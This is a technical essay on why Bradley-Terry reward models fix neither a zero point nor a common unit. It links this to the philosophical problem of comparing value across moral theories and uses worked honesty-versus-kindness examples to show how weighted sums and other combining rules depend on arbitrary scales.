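# Scale and Shift Indeterminacy of Bradley-Terry Reward Models as a Problem of Comparing Value Across Moral Theories

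## Reward models, moral theories and the missing common unit

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response to a prompt a single score. Developers fit it to comparisons, in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The comparisons carry information about differences between responses to the same prompt, so they do not set a zero point for the scores. The size of a score difference also depends partly on how noisy the comparisons were and how the training went. This does limited harm when there is only one reward model, but it matters much more when a developer trains one on judgments of honesty and another on judgments of kindness and adds their scores, because somebody must then decide how many points of kindness a point of honesty is worth.

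Moral philosophers call a nearly identical difficulty the problem of intertheoretic value comparison. Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right, and wants to weigh what is at stake under each, needs to know how large a difference in value on one theory is in the terms of the other.

### Training from preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score higher. In this step the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers now combine this procedure with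 several other kinds of training, but it remains the usual way to teach a model qualities that nobody can check mechanically.

The standard reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Zermelo devised in 1928 for chess and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

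P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any score difference into a probability. The odds that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ are e raised to the score difference. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 (a 73% chance), and a difference of 2 means about 7.4 to 1 (88%).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes none of the predicted probabilities, as Lambert notes.

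A policy that pursues the reward without restraint tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers guard against this with a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the policy's objective becomes

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from which training began. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The number β sets the price of drift. This objective has an exact solution:

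π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Ideal training thus takes the starting odds between two responses and multiplies them by e raised to their score difference divided by β. The ranking of the responses fixes the direction of the push, and the size of the score differences fixes its strength.

### One reward model per principle

A rater who picks the better of two responses weighs several qualities at once, and these can conflict. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for a single reward model to do well on both, so Meta trained a separate one for each.

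More recent evidence points the same way. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports on fifty-four small reward models trained on a public dataset with a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. Some models saw only one part and others saw both. Of the correct verdicts reached by at least one single-principle model, the mixed models also reached an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is harsh, since three models guessing at random between two responses would produce a figure of 50%. But some of the losses are hard to explain by guessing. On a set of questions that a model ought to refuse, the harmlessness-only models were right 89% of the time, and the mixed models kept only a third of the correct verdicts. They kept 87% on refusing offensive requests, which is a simpler behaviour. Even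 where the mixed models kept the right verdict, their scores were closer to zero, so changing the training mix altered the size of the score differences as well as their direction.

Separate reward models also let a developer change the balance between principles without retraining the models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) claims this as one advantage of using one model per principle.

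The balance affects users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used three reward models at Meta, which scored helpfulness, safety and the probability that a user would answer with a heart emoji. They held the first two weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the third at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, heart weights of 0.1 and 0.3 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and 28%, and the average helpfulness score fell further at the higher weight. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so Meta was not adding three scores for the same response, but the weights still applied to different kinds of quantities. The helpfulness model was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons by expert annotators, and the heart model was a classifier fitted to single reactions. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 alone therefore do not establish how much each principle counts.

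### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks whether a short story is good enough to submit to a magazine, and it is not. Response A is the blunt truth, B is a vague answer and C is a comforting falsehood. An honesty model scores them 2, 1 and 0. A kindness model scores them 0, 0 and k, where k is positive. The developer weights honesty by 0.48 and kindness by 0.52, then adds the weighted scores for each response.

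| Response | Honesty | Kindness | Weighted sum if k = 1 | Weighted sum if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt truth | 2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B: vague answer | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C: comforting falsehood | 0 | k | 0.52 | 3.12 |

The blunt truth scores highest when k = 1, but the comforting falsehood scores highest by a wide margin when k = 6. The switch happens at a k of about 1.85. Changing k doesn't change the weights or the ranking within each principle. The honesty model still ranks A above B above C, and the kindness model still ranks C first, with A and B tied.

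The choice of k also affects the trained policy. If the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the formula for the ideal policy implies that training with k = 1 yields A about 44% of the time, B 27% and C 28%. With k = 6, it yields C about 84% of the time.

Both models express differences in log-odds, but this does not give them a common unit of value. Log-odds measure how reliably raters pick one response over another, and raters can be nearly unanimous about a trivial difference in kindness but divided about a serious difference in honesty. In addition, k can vary with the details of training.

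### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is morally uncertain about whether she is obliged to give the money away. In the book's framework, Alice has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each moral theory she takes seriously. Each theory assigns each of her options some choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

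The simplest rule, My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. It needs no exchange rate between theories. If the weights are read as credences, it selects C from the three responses for any value of k, because kindness has the highest credence, 0.52. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how one counts theories. If kindness were split into two slightly different versions with 0.26 each, honesty would become the favourite at 0.48 and the rule would select A, though nothing of substance had changed. A second rule, My Favorite Option, avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. It selects C before and after the split.

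Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with an action that benefits a human very slightly and does massive harm to animals of some species. Under either rule, a person with 49% credence that those animals have moral standing would go ahead. This looks reckless to many philosophers. Some others, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that a person's uncertainty about basic moral principles affects what they ought to do, so for them the question of trade-offs does not arise.

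Those who want stakes to count usually propose to maximize expected choiceworthiness, by analogy with the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts. The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

EC(a) = C₁ · CW₁(a) + C₂ · CW₂(a) + …,

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that theory. The right option is the one with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, carried this formula into machine learning by treating each theory's choiceworthiness as a reward and training an agent on the credence-weighted sum. They also saw what could go wrong with it. If one theory's value comes in "utils" and the other's in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight merely because its numbers are larger.

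There is no agreed way to convert between the units in which different moral theories measure value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person can kill one innocent to save five and divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids such killing. Whether she should kill depends on whether four net deaths on the first theory weigh more or less than one violation on the second, and it is unclear what could settle that. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) applies the same framework to AI systems and reads credences as shares of a population. It observes that a prohibition on torture might carry ten times the penalty that consequentialism assigns to the same act, but leaves open how anyone should arrive at such figures.

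### Scales, units and zeros

The amount of information in a set of scores depends on which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three relevant kinds of scale.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that make no difference | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that preserves the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and ratios of differences | Multiplying by a positive k and adding any c | Temperature in Celsius |
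| Ratio | All of that, and ratios of levels | Multiplying by a positive k | Length |

On an ordinal scale, the honesty scores (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C are equivalent to (100, 1, 0), because the ranking is the same. On an interval scale, they are equivalent to (25, 15, 5), where the steps from C to B and from B to A are still equal, but not to (100, 1, 0), where the second step is 99 times as large as the first. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to infer from scores of 2 and 1 that A is "twice as honest" as B.

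Comparisons between two theories come in different strengths as well. Two theories are unit-comparable if a difference on one can be so many times a difference on the other. They are level-comparable if the choiceworthiness of an option on one can be higher or lower than that of an option on the other. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires interval scales and unit-comparability, and nothing more. The reason is visible in the difference between two options:

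EC(a) − EC(b) = C₁ · [CW₁(a) − CW₁(b)] + C₂ · [CW₂(a) − CW₂(b)].

A constant added to every value of CW₂ cancels inside the bracket. Adding 10 to all three kindness scores raises every weighted sum by 5.2 and does not change the winner. Multiplying CW₂ by k has exactly the same effect as replacing the credence C₂ with k · C₂. In the example, moving from k = 1 to k = 6 ranks the responses as if k had stayed at 1 and the developer had changed the weights from 0.48 and 0.52 to about 0.13 and 0.87. The weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone has fixed the units.

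Shifting a reward model's zero point doesn't change which response wins under a weighted sum, but it can under other rules. A cautious developer might instead choose the response whose lowest score is highest. With k = 1, all three responses have a lowest score of 0 and tie. Adding 10 to every kindness score makes A win, and subtracting 10 makes C win, so this rule needs level-comparability.

### Where the analogy stops

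A moral theory is a claim about what people ought to do, and it is true or false. A reward model is a fitted predictor of how raters judge responses on some principle, and its scores can reflect things that no rater had in mind. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models. Even with identical preference data and fine-tuning, the Llama-based models favoured "agency" (roughly, competence and self-assertion) and the Gemma-based ones "communion" (warmth and ties to others). The study traced the difference to the underlying language models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also found differences among similarly trained reward models. So two honesty models could assign different gaps between the blunt truth and the vague answer without representing different views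 of honesty.

The analogy is also imperfect because a reward model outputs a real number for every response, whereas many moral theories have no such scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kantian ethics, which sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and does not make murder ten times as wrong as lying.

Finally, honesty and kindness can both matter at once, whereas rival moral theories cannot all be true. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) suggests reading several reward functions as different moral reasons, or as different respects in which an action can be good. On that reading, 0.48 is a judgment of importance, not a degree of belief. MacAskill and colleagues let their "theories" stand for particular moral considerations too. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the evidence that could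 settle the unit differs. A developer can ask raters how much kindness they would give up for a given gain in honesty, and their answers bear directly on the weights. Asking people how utilitarianism compares with Kantian ethics would show what they believe about the two theories, which may not be enough to establish that the theories share a unit.

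## What comparison data determine about a reward: mathematical results

Raters' comparisons are the main evidence about a principle-specific reward. Data identify a quantity if unlimited data would determine its value under the assumed statistical model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify the size of score differences but never the zero point of the scores. The differences are measured in units of the raters' noise, and that unit can differ between principles.

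### The zero point

Take any reward r and any function C that assigns one number to each prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The two rewards therefore fit every dataset equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, state the result with a constant that can vary by prompt. An honesty model could score every answer about short stories ten points above every answer about tax law, and no comparison between two answers to the same question would be evidence against it.

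*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if comparisons link all the responses to a single prompt, directly or through a chain, any scores that reproduce the log-odds are unique up to an added constant. This is because once one response has a score, each comparison fixes the score of the next response in the chain. If the comparisons do not link all the responses, each linked group has its own constant.

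Real preference data are much sparser than this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response typically appears in only one comparison. The network fills the gaps by generalizing from similar text, so C(x) depends on the network's starting weights and training. Raters could constrain C(x) by comparing answers to different questions, because C(x₁) − C(x₂) would no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons because they expect them to produce better reward models. But each model would still have one undetermined overall constant, so the zero of the honesty model would still have no relation to the zero of the kindness model.

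Shifting the reward by C(x) does not change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and the normalizing factor Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), which cancels. The shift does affect any rule with an absolute cutoff, such as "discard responses that score below zero". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the lack of a trustworthy acceptance threshold among the main weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models.

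A shift can also change the best plan when an agent collects reward repeatedly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid world in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes +1, the best plan is to avoid the goal forever, yet comparisons between paths of equal length stay the same. This problem doesn't arise when a language model receives one score per response, as is usual. But if a developer summed scores over the turns of a conversation, adding a positive constant to each score would favour long conversations.

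### Noise as the unit

Comparisons determine the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward. If two responses differ in score by 1, the model predicts that the higher-scoring one will be preferred 73% of the time. Doubling every score raises that prediction to 88%, and a large enough dataset would refute one of the two predictions. It does not follow that a score difference of 1 stands for a fixed amount of honesty or kindness.

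A derivation in Sun and colleagues shows where the unit comes from. Suppose each response has a value v(y), and a rater perceives that value plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of width s, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((v(y₁) − v(y₂)) / s).

The Bradley-Terry model sets s to 1, so its reward r is v/s, the value divided by the noise. Comparisons identify only this ratio, because doubling all the values and the noise produces the same data. Knox and colleagues likewise observe that, unless choices are deterministic, scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the "temperature" of the choice rule, which plays the role of s.

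In the short story example, suppose the comforting falsehood C is 3 units of v kinder than the other two responses. Raters with s = 3 produce a kindness model with k = 1, and more careful raters with s = 0.5 produce one with k = 6. The two groups hold the same view of kindness, but the weighted sum is highest for the blunt truth A with the first group's model and for C with the second's. A developer who pays for more careful kindness ratings therefore gives kindness more weight, perhaps without noticing.

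Carelessness is only one source of noise. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, each rater answers consistently, and the randomness comes from drawing raters with different biases. On that reading, s measures disagreement between people, and a principle that divides raters receives small score differences.

Bradley-Terry also assumes a particular shape for the noise. Normally distributed errors give a different model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927, and the two models differ even in the ratios of reward differences. If raters split 73 to 27 on one pair of responses and 99.9% agree on another, the second gap is 6.9 times the first under Bradley-Terry and 5.0 times under Thurstone. In principle, data could decide between the models. If 73.1% of raters prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry predicts that 88.1% prefer A to C, and Thurstone predicts 89.1%. But detecting a one-point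 difference would take thousands of ratings of the same pair, and most preference datasets have only one rating per pair.

### What noisy and noiseless choices reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. In its setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states and collects rewards, and raters compare whole trajectories by total reward. A response to a prompt corresponds to a trajectory with a single reward at the end.

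Their theorems on noisy comparisons assume the Bradley-Terry form with a known noise level. Under these assumptions, comparisons of complete trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to one constant shared by all trajectories. If raters can also compare fragments of any length, the comparisons determine this constant too, because an empty fragment has a total reward of zero by definition and so provides the zero point that comparisons between responses lack.

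Noiseless comparisons determine less about the rewards than noisy ones. They are always consistent with multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments they are also consistent with any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, while in others they determine everything except the common factor. They can determine this much when they rank sums of rewards, because a rater who prefers one large reward to two small ones gives information about their relative sizes. When each response has a single score, there are no sums to compare, so noiseless comparisons determine only the order of the scores.

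Raters' mistakes can make comparison data more informative, because the error rate depends on the size of the reward gap. If raters favour C over A 95% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the reward gap between C and A is about three times the gap between C and B. Raters who never err would choose C every time in both pairs, so their choices would not show the relative size of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the relative sizes. Their theorems also take the noise level as given. If it is unknown, the data identify only the product of the noise parameter and the reward, which is again the ratio v/s.

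Choices between lotteries can reveal the sizes of reward differences without relying on noise in the rater's choices. If a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B's reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine total reward up to an added constant and a positive factor. This gives an interval scale, which is all that maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires of each theory individually. The unit is still undetermined, so lotteries within honesty and lotteries within kindness would not establish an exchange rate between the two.

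Knox and colleagues give a small example of the problem with knowing only the order of outcomes. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is better on average than the safe action if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. A noiseless rater who compares outcomes ranks them the same way in both cases, with winning first, safety second and losing last. A weighted sum across principles has the same structure as this gamble, with weights in place of probabilities, so we can't tell whether A or C has the higher sum just from knowing that C is kinder and less honest than A.

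### Reward and attention

So far the noise has had the same width for every pair of responses. Xing drops this assumption. In that model, the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another are

log-odds = d + a · (difference in reward),

where a measures how much attention the rater gives to the relevant difference and d is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. The reward here is what the rater would judge after considering everything relevant. A pair may therefore produce an even split because the two responses are about equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to see.

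Choices alone cannot separate these cases. If there are no defaults, any scores that rank each compared pair the way the majority does can fit the data perfectly, with each pair's attention level set to its observed log-odds divided by its score gap. Honesty scores of (2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0) for A, B and C can then fit the same data equally well. If defaults may also vary freely from pair to pair, any scores fit, including ones that rank the responses backwards. More comparisons do not help, because the competing explanations predict the same choices.

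The theorem depends on how much freedom the model allows. If attention is the same for every pair and defaults are absent, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly and the reward is only rescaled, which Xing calls harmless. That is correct for a single reward model, but rescaling can change which answer wins when a developer adds two reward models together. Raters can judge an answer's warmth by reading it but may have to check facts to judge its honesty, so their attention may be lower for honesty. If low attention halved all the honesty scores in the example, the weighted sum of A would fall from 0.96 to 0.48. With k = 1, C would then win with 0.52. How much attention differs between honesty and kindness is an empirical question that ordinary comparison data could not settle.

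Uneven attention within one principle can even make the fitted ranking wrong. Xing considers three responses whose true order is A, B, C. In one version of the example, about 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Each majority prefers the better response, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its score. No set of scores can reproduce all three log-odds, because the log-odds for A over B and B over C do not add up to the log-odds for A over C. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, show this kind of circular inconsistency to a greater degree than sampling error would explain. Such inconsistency can have other causes, so the finding is stronger evidence against a perfect scalar reward than for uneven attention as the explanation.

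The difficulty extends beyond this model of raters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learners that infer a person's rewards and decision process together from one stream of behaviour. If such a learner favours the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions are always available. Separating values from noise requires an assumption or another kind of evidence. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can add information missing from the choices.

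### When the raters never disagree

When raters are unanimous, their judgments contain no noise to set the unit of reward. Suppose every rater says that C is kinder than A and kinder than B. The loss for each comparison is log(1 + e^(−k)), where k is the reward gap between C and the other option. This loss keeps falling as k grows and never reaches a minimum, so the best-fitting k is infinite. If the trained model has a finite k, that value comes from something other than the raters' judgments.

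One candidate is regularization, a penalty on large values that developers add to the loss. With a penalty of λk²/2, training minimizes

log(1 + e^(−k)) + λk²/2,

and the solution satisfies λk = 1/(1 + e^k). The strength of the penalty then decides which response wins, since A's weighted sum is 0.96 throughout.

| λ | Fitted k | Predicted share of raters who find C kinder | Weighted sum for C | Winner |
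|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 0.85 | A |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | 1.75 | C |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 2.73 | C |

The switch from A to C happens at a λ of about 0.074. Developers choose λ to help a reward model predict new comparisons, without considering the relative importance of kindness and honesty.

Without a penalty, the length of training sets the scale. If k starts at 0 and follows the slope of the loss downhill, reaching a given k takes time proportional to k + e^k − 1. In those units, the winner switches to C at about 7, and k reaches 6 at about 408. After that, each tenfold increase in training time adds roughly 2.3 to k. A real network has millions or billions of parameters and will not follow this curve exactly, but widening the gap still lowers its loss.

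Near-unanimity is almost as troublesome. If 99 raters in 100 prefer C, the fitted k is 4.6, and if 999 in 1,000 do, it is 6.9. A few dissenting or mistaken labels can therefore move the scale more than a change of opinion about how much kindness matters. And when each pair has only one label, a network flexible enough to memorize the dataset fits every pair as if the raters were unanimous, even if they would have disagreed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and proposes a regularizer that guarantees a finite optimum.

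A scale that grows without bound also weakens the KL penalty. As k grows, the factor exp(0.52k/β) pushes the ideal policy towards always giving C, for any fixed β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes a related concern about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The concern, which comes from the argument behind a rival method called IPO, is that deterministic or nearly deterministic preferences make DPO overfit and ignore the KL term.

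### How much the scale varies in practice

In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on the same 99,926 comparisons, with one pass through the data. Three were standard Bradley-Terry models that differed only in their random seed. Their average absolute score gaps on new pairs were 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46, so the largest scale was about 8% above the smallest. Their accuracies were nearly the same, between 74.3% and 74.9%.

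Changes to the training objective had a bigger effect. Across five objectives with three seeds each, the average gap ranged from 1.22 to 1.57, a difference of 28%, while accuracy stayed between 73.4% and 74.9%. Lin and colleagues also replaced the hard labels, which treat each choice as certain, with soft targets, such as a 0.9 probability that one response is preferred. Under the standard Bradley-Terry loss, three ways of assigning these targets shrank the gaps to 90%, 83% and 82% of their original size. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point in each case.

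These differences would reverse close decisions but not lopsided ones. In the example, k would have to rise from 1 to 1.85 before the winner changed, and no seed in this experiment came near that. However, all the models learned from the same data for the same length of time. Two models for different principles would normally also differ in their raters and in the difficulty of their comparisons, so their scales could be much further apart.

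Longer training seems to increase the scale, as the calculation for unanimous raters suggests. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked two reward models with about three billion parameters each. A reward model computes its score by multiplying the hidden state, a vector that represents the response, by a final layer of weights. The size of the final layer stayed close to 1, but the average distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses kept growing during training. This distance alone does not measure the score gap, which also depends on the direction of the difference between the hidden states, but the Bradley-Terry loss favors growth in both the distance and the gap.

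Developers have good reasons to stop training at a particular point, but those reasons concern accuracy rather than the reward's unit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model for one epoch because longer schedules gave worse results. Another team with a different dataset might find that two epochs work best and end up with a larger unit.

Fitting a temperature on held-out comparisons, as Lin and colleagues do in one analysis, can remove much of the inflation or shrinkage that training introduced. The method divides all the scores by one number, chosen so that predicted probabilities match observed choices as closely as possible. This restores the log-odds unit, but that unit still depends on the raters' noise, so two well-calibrated models can be as incommensurable as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of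 deep learning, recommends judging reward models by held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour, and advises against reading a raw score as absolute utility.

Finite data can leave a reward model's ranking of responses uncertain, as well as its scale. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On data similar to the training data, the accuracies of the models trained on comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But the highest-scoring of 16 responses differed more than half the time between two models with different pretraining seeds. Shifting or positively rescaling the rewards cannot remove these differences, because neither changes which response a model scores highest.

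### Which uses survive the ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Sun and colleagues argue that many uses pass even with very little information. To pick the best of several responses, for example, the scores only have to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary and propose training an ordinary classifier to learn the order, comparing the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs.

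The argument works for selection by a single reward model, but not for training with a KL penalty. If the starting policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1, honesty scores of (2, 1, 0) produce A about 67% of the time. Scores of (100, 1, 0) have the same order but produce A practically always. The argument also does not apply to sums of rewards, because an increasing transformation of one term can change which option has the largest sum.

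Rules for combining several reward models differ in which changes to the rewards can affect the result. In the table, "same winner" means that the change can never affect which response comes first.

| Rule | Adding a constant to one model's scores | Multiplying one model's scores by a positive factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Same winner | Winner can change |
| Minimum across models | Winner can change | Winner can change |
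| Median across three or more models | Winner can change | Winner can change |
| Product of positive scores | Winner can change | Same winner |
| Highest-weighted model alone | Same winner | Same winner |

A cautious rule chooses the response whose lowest score is highest. Under this rule, even small shifts can decide the winner. Adding 1.5 to every kindness score makes the lowest scores of A, B and C 1.5, 1 and 0, so A wins. Adding 3 to every honesty score instead, with k = 6, makes the lowest scores 0, 0 and 3, so C wins.

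Under the minimum, scaling up the kindness scores can favor the most honest response, which may surprise someone used to weighted sums. Let the honesty scores be (3, 2, 1) and the kindness scores be (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which are the original scores shifted with k = 1. The minimum selects C. Multiplying the kindness scores by 5 gives (2.5, 2.5, 7.5), and the minimum now selects A. This happens because A's lowest score was its kindness score, which rose from 0.5 to 2.5, whereas C's lowest score is its honesty score, which stayed at 1.

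The median has a similar problem. Suppose three models score one response 2, 1 and 0 and another 0, 0 and 3. The medians are 1 and 0. Adding 2.5 to both of the second model's scores changes the medians to 2 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when reward models have different constants, so they added a small penalty that draws scores towards zero. They were combining models trained for the same task. With models of different principles, differences in scale would remain even if the constants were equal.

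Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of scale, because rescaling one model multiplies every response's product by the same factor, but it requires a meaningful zero. If responses A, B and C have honesty scores of (3, 2, 1) and kindness scores of (1, 1, 2), the products are 3, 2 and 2, and A wins. Adding 2 to each honesty score changes the products to 5, 4 and 6, and C wins. Bradley-Terry data don't determine a zero, so the product replaces an arbitrary choice of scale with an arbitrary choice of zero. Following only the highest-weighted model avoids both choices but ignores every other principle.

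Developers who use a single reward model seldom have to think about its scale, because tuning the KL coefficient β corrects for it. Multiplying both the reward r and β by c leaves r/β, and therefore the ideal policy, unchanged. Developers tune β anyway, by watching how far the policy drifts and how good its responses are, so they don't need to measure the scale.

With two reward models, the exponent in the ideal policy is (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β. Multiplying both rewards by the same factor still leaves the policy unchanged if β is multiplied by that factor too. Multiplying only r₂ by c can't be offset this way, because β would have to stay the same to preserve the first term and be multiplied by c to preserve the second. In the example with k = 6, raising β from 1 to 6 reduces the share of comforting falsehoods from 84% to 43%, mostly by pulling the policy back towards its starting point. The share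 of the blunt truth rises only to 30%, and if the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability, no positive value of β can make the blunt truth the most common answer.

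## Philosophical arguments on whether moral theories share a unit of value

Even unlimited comparisons within honesty and within kindness don't determine how many points of kindness a point of honesty is worth. Philosophers have asked whether any such exchange rate exists between two moral theories. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) separates the question of what would make a claim about the rate true from the question of how anyone could discover the rate. The philosophers in this debate all write about moral theories, so the applications to reward models are extensions of their arguments and not their own claims.

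### Doubts that a common unit exists

James Hudson, who stated the problem in 1989, imagined someone torn between a theory on which only pleasure has value and one on which only self-realization does. To weigh her options, she would need to know how much pleasure is worth one unit of self-realization. Hudson concluded that she cannot believe in a common measure, because she is certain that one of the two is worth nothing. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that each moral system is its own way of viewing reality, and that comparing the weights different systems give to right and wrong choices is "essentially meaningless". The lack of such comparisons is also one of Brian Hedden's main objections to weighing theories against each other. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, counts Hedden among those who think people should act on the true moral theory, whatever they believe.

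MacAskill replies that the sceptics typically generalize from one or two hard examples. People also compare theories in ordinary life. For example, someone may think that if Peter Singer is right, they owe the distant poor far more than they had supposed. This comparison seems both meaningful and true, but it doesn't supply the number, or at least the range, that a weighted sum needs.

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) sets out a more technical argument from Ittay Nissan-Rozen. A theory's numbers only represent how it ranks options, including risky ones. Shifting or stretching the numbers represents the same ranking equally well, so there is no fact about how units compare across theories. Tarsney replies that many theories start with quantities and derive the ranking from them, as classical utilitarianism does with amounts of pleasure and pain. The argument would also prove too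 much. Numbers that represent people's preferences can be shifted and stretched in the same way, so it would imply that one person's slow and agonizing death is no greater a harm than another person's mild itch.

Tarsney's first answer is much weaker when applied to reward models. A Bradley-Terry score is a representation of choices, and nothing in an honesty model corresponds to pleasure in utilitarianism. Even if the raters had some real quantity in mind, the score measures it only relative to the noise in their choices. A sceptic could therefore be right about reward models even if moral theories do share a unit of value.

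### Working back from decisions

Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 that we infer how value compares across moral theories from judgments about what to do. Suppose you have 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% credence in one that favours B, but you judge that you should choose A. If the right choice maximizes expected choiceworthiness, A's advantage over B on the first theory must be at least nine times B's advantage over A on the second.

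MacAskill objects that this reverses the order of explanation. Kate, for example, has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending and 20% in Singer's view that she has strong duties to give. It seems that she should donate, but only because we can already see that more is at stake on Singer's view. Tarsney adds that Ross's method does not explain the rates it produces.

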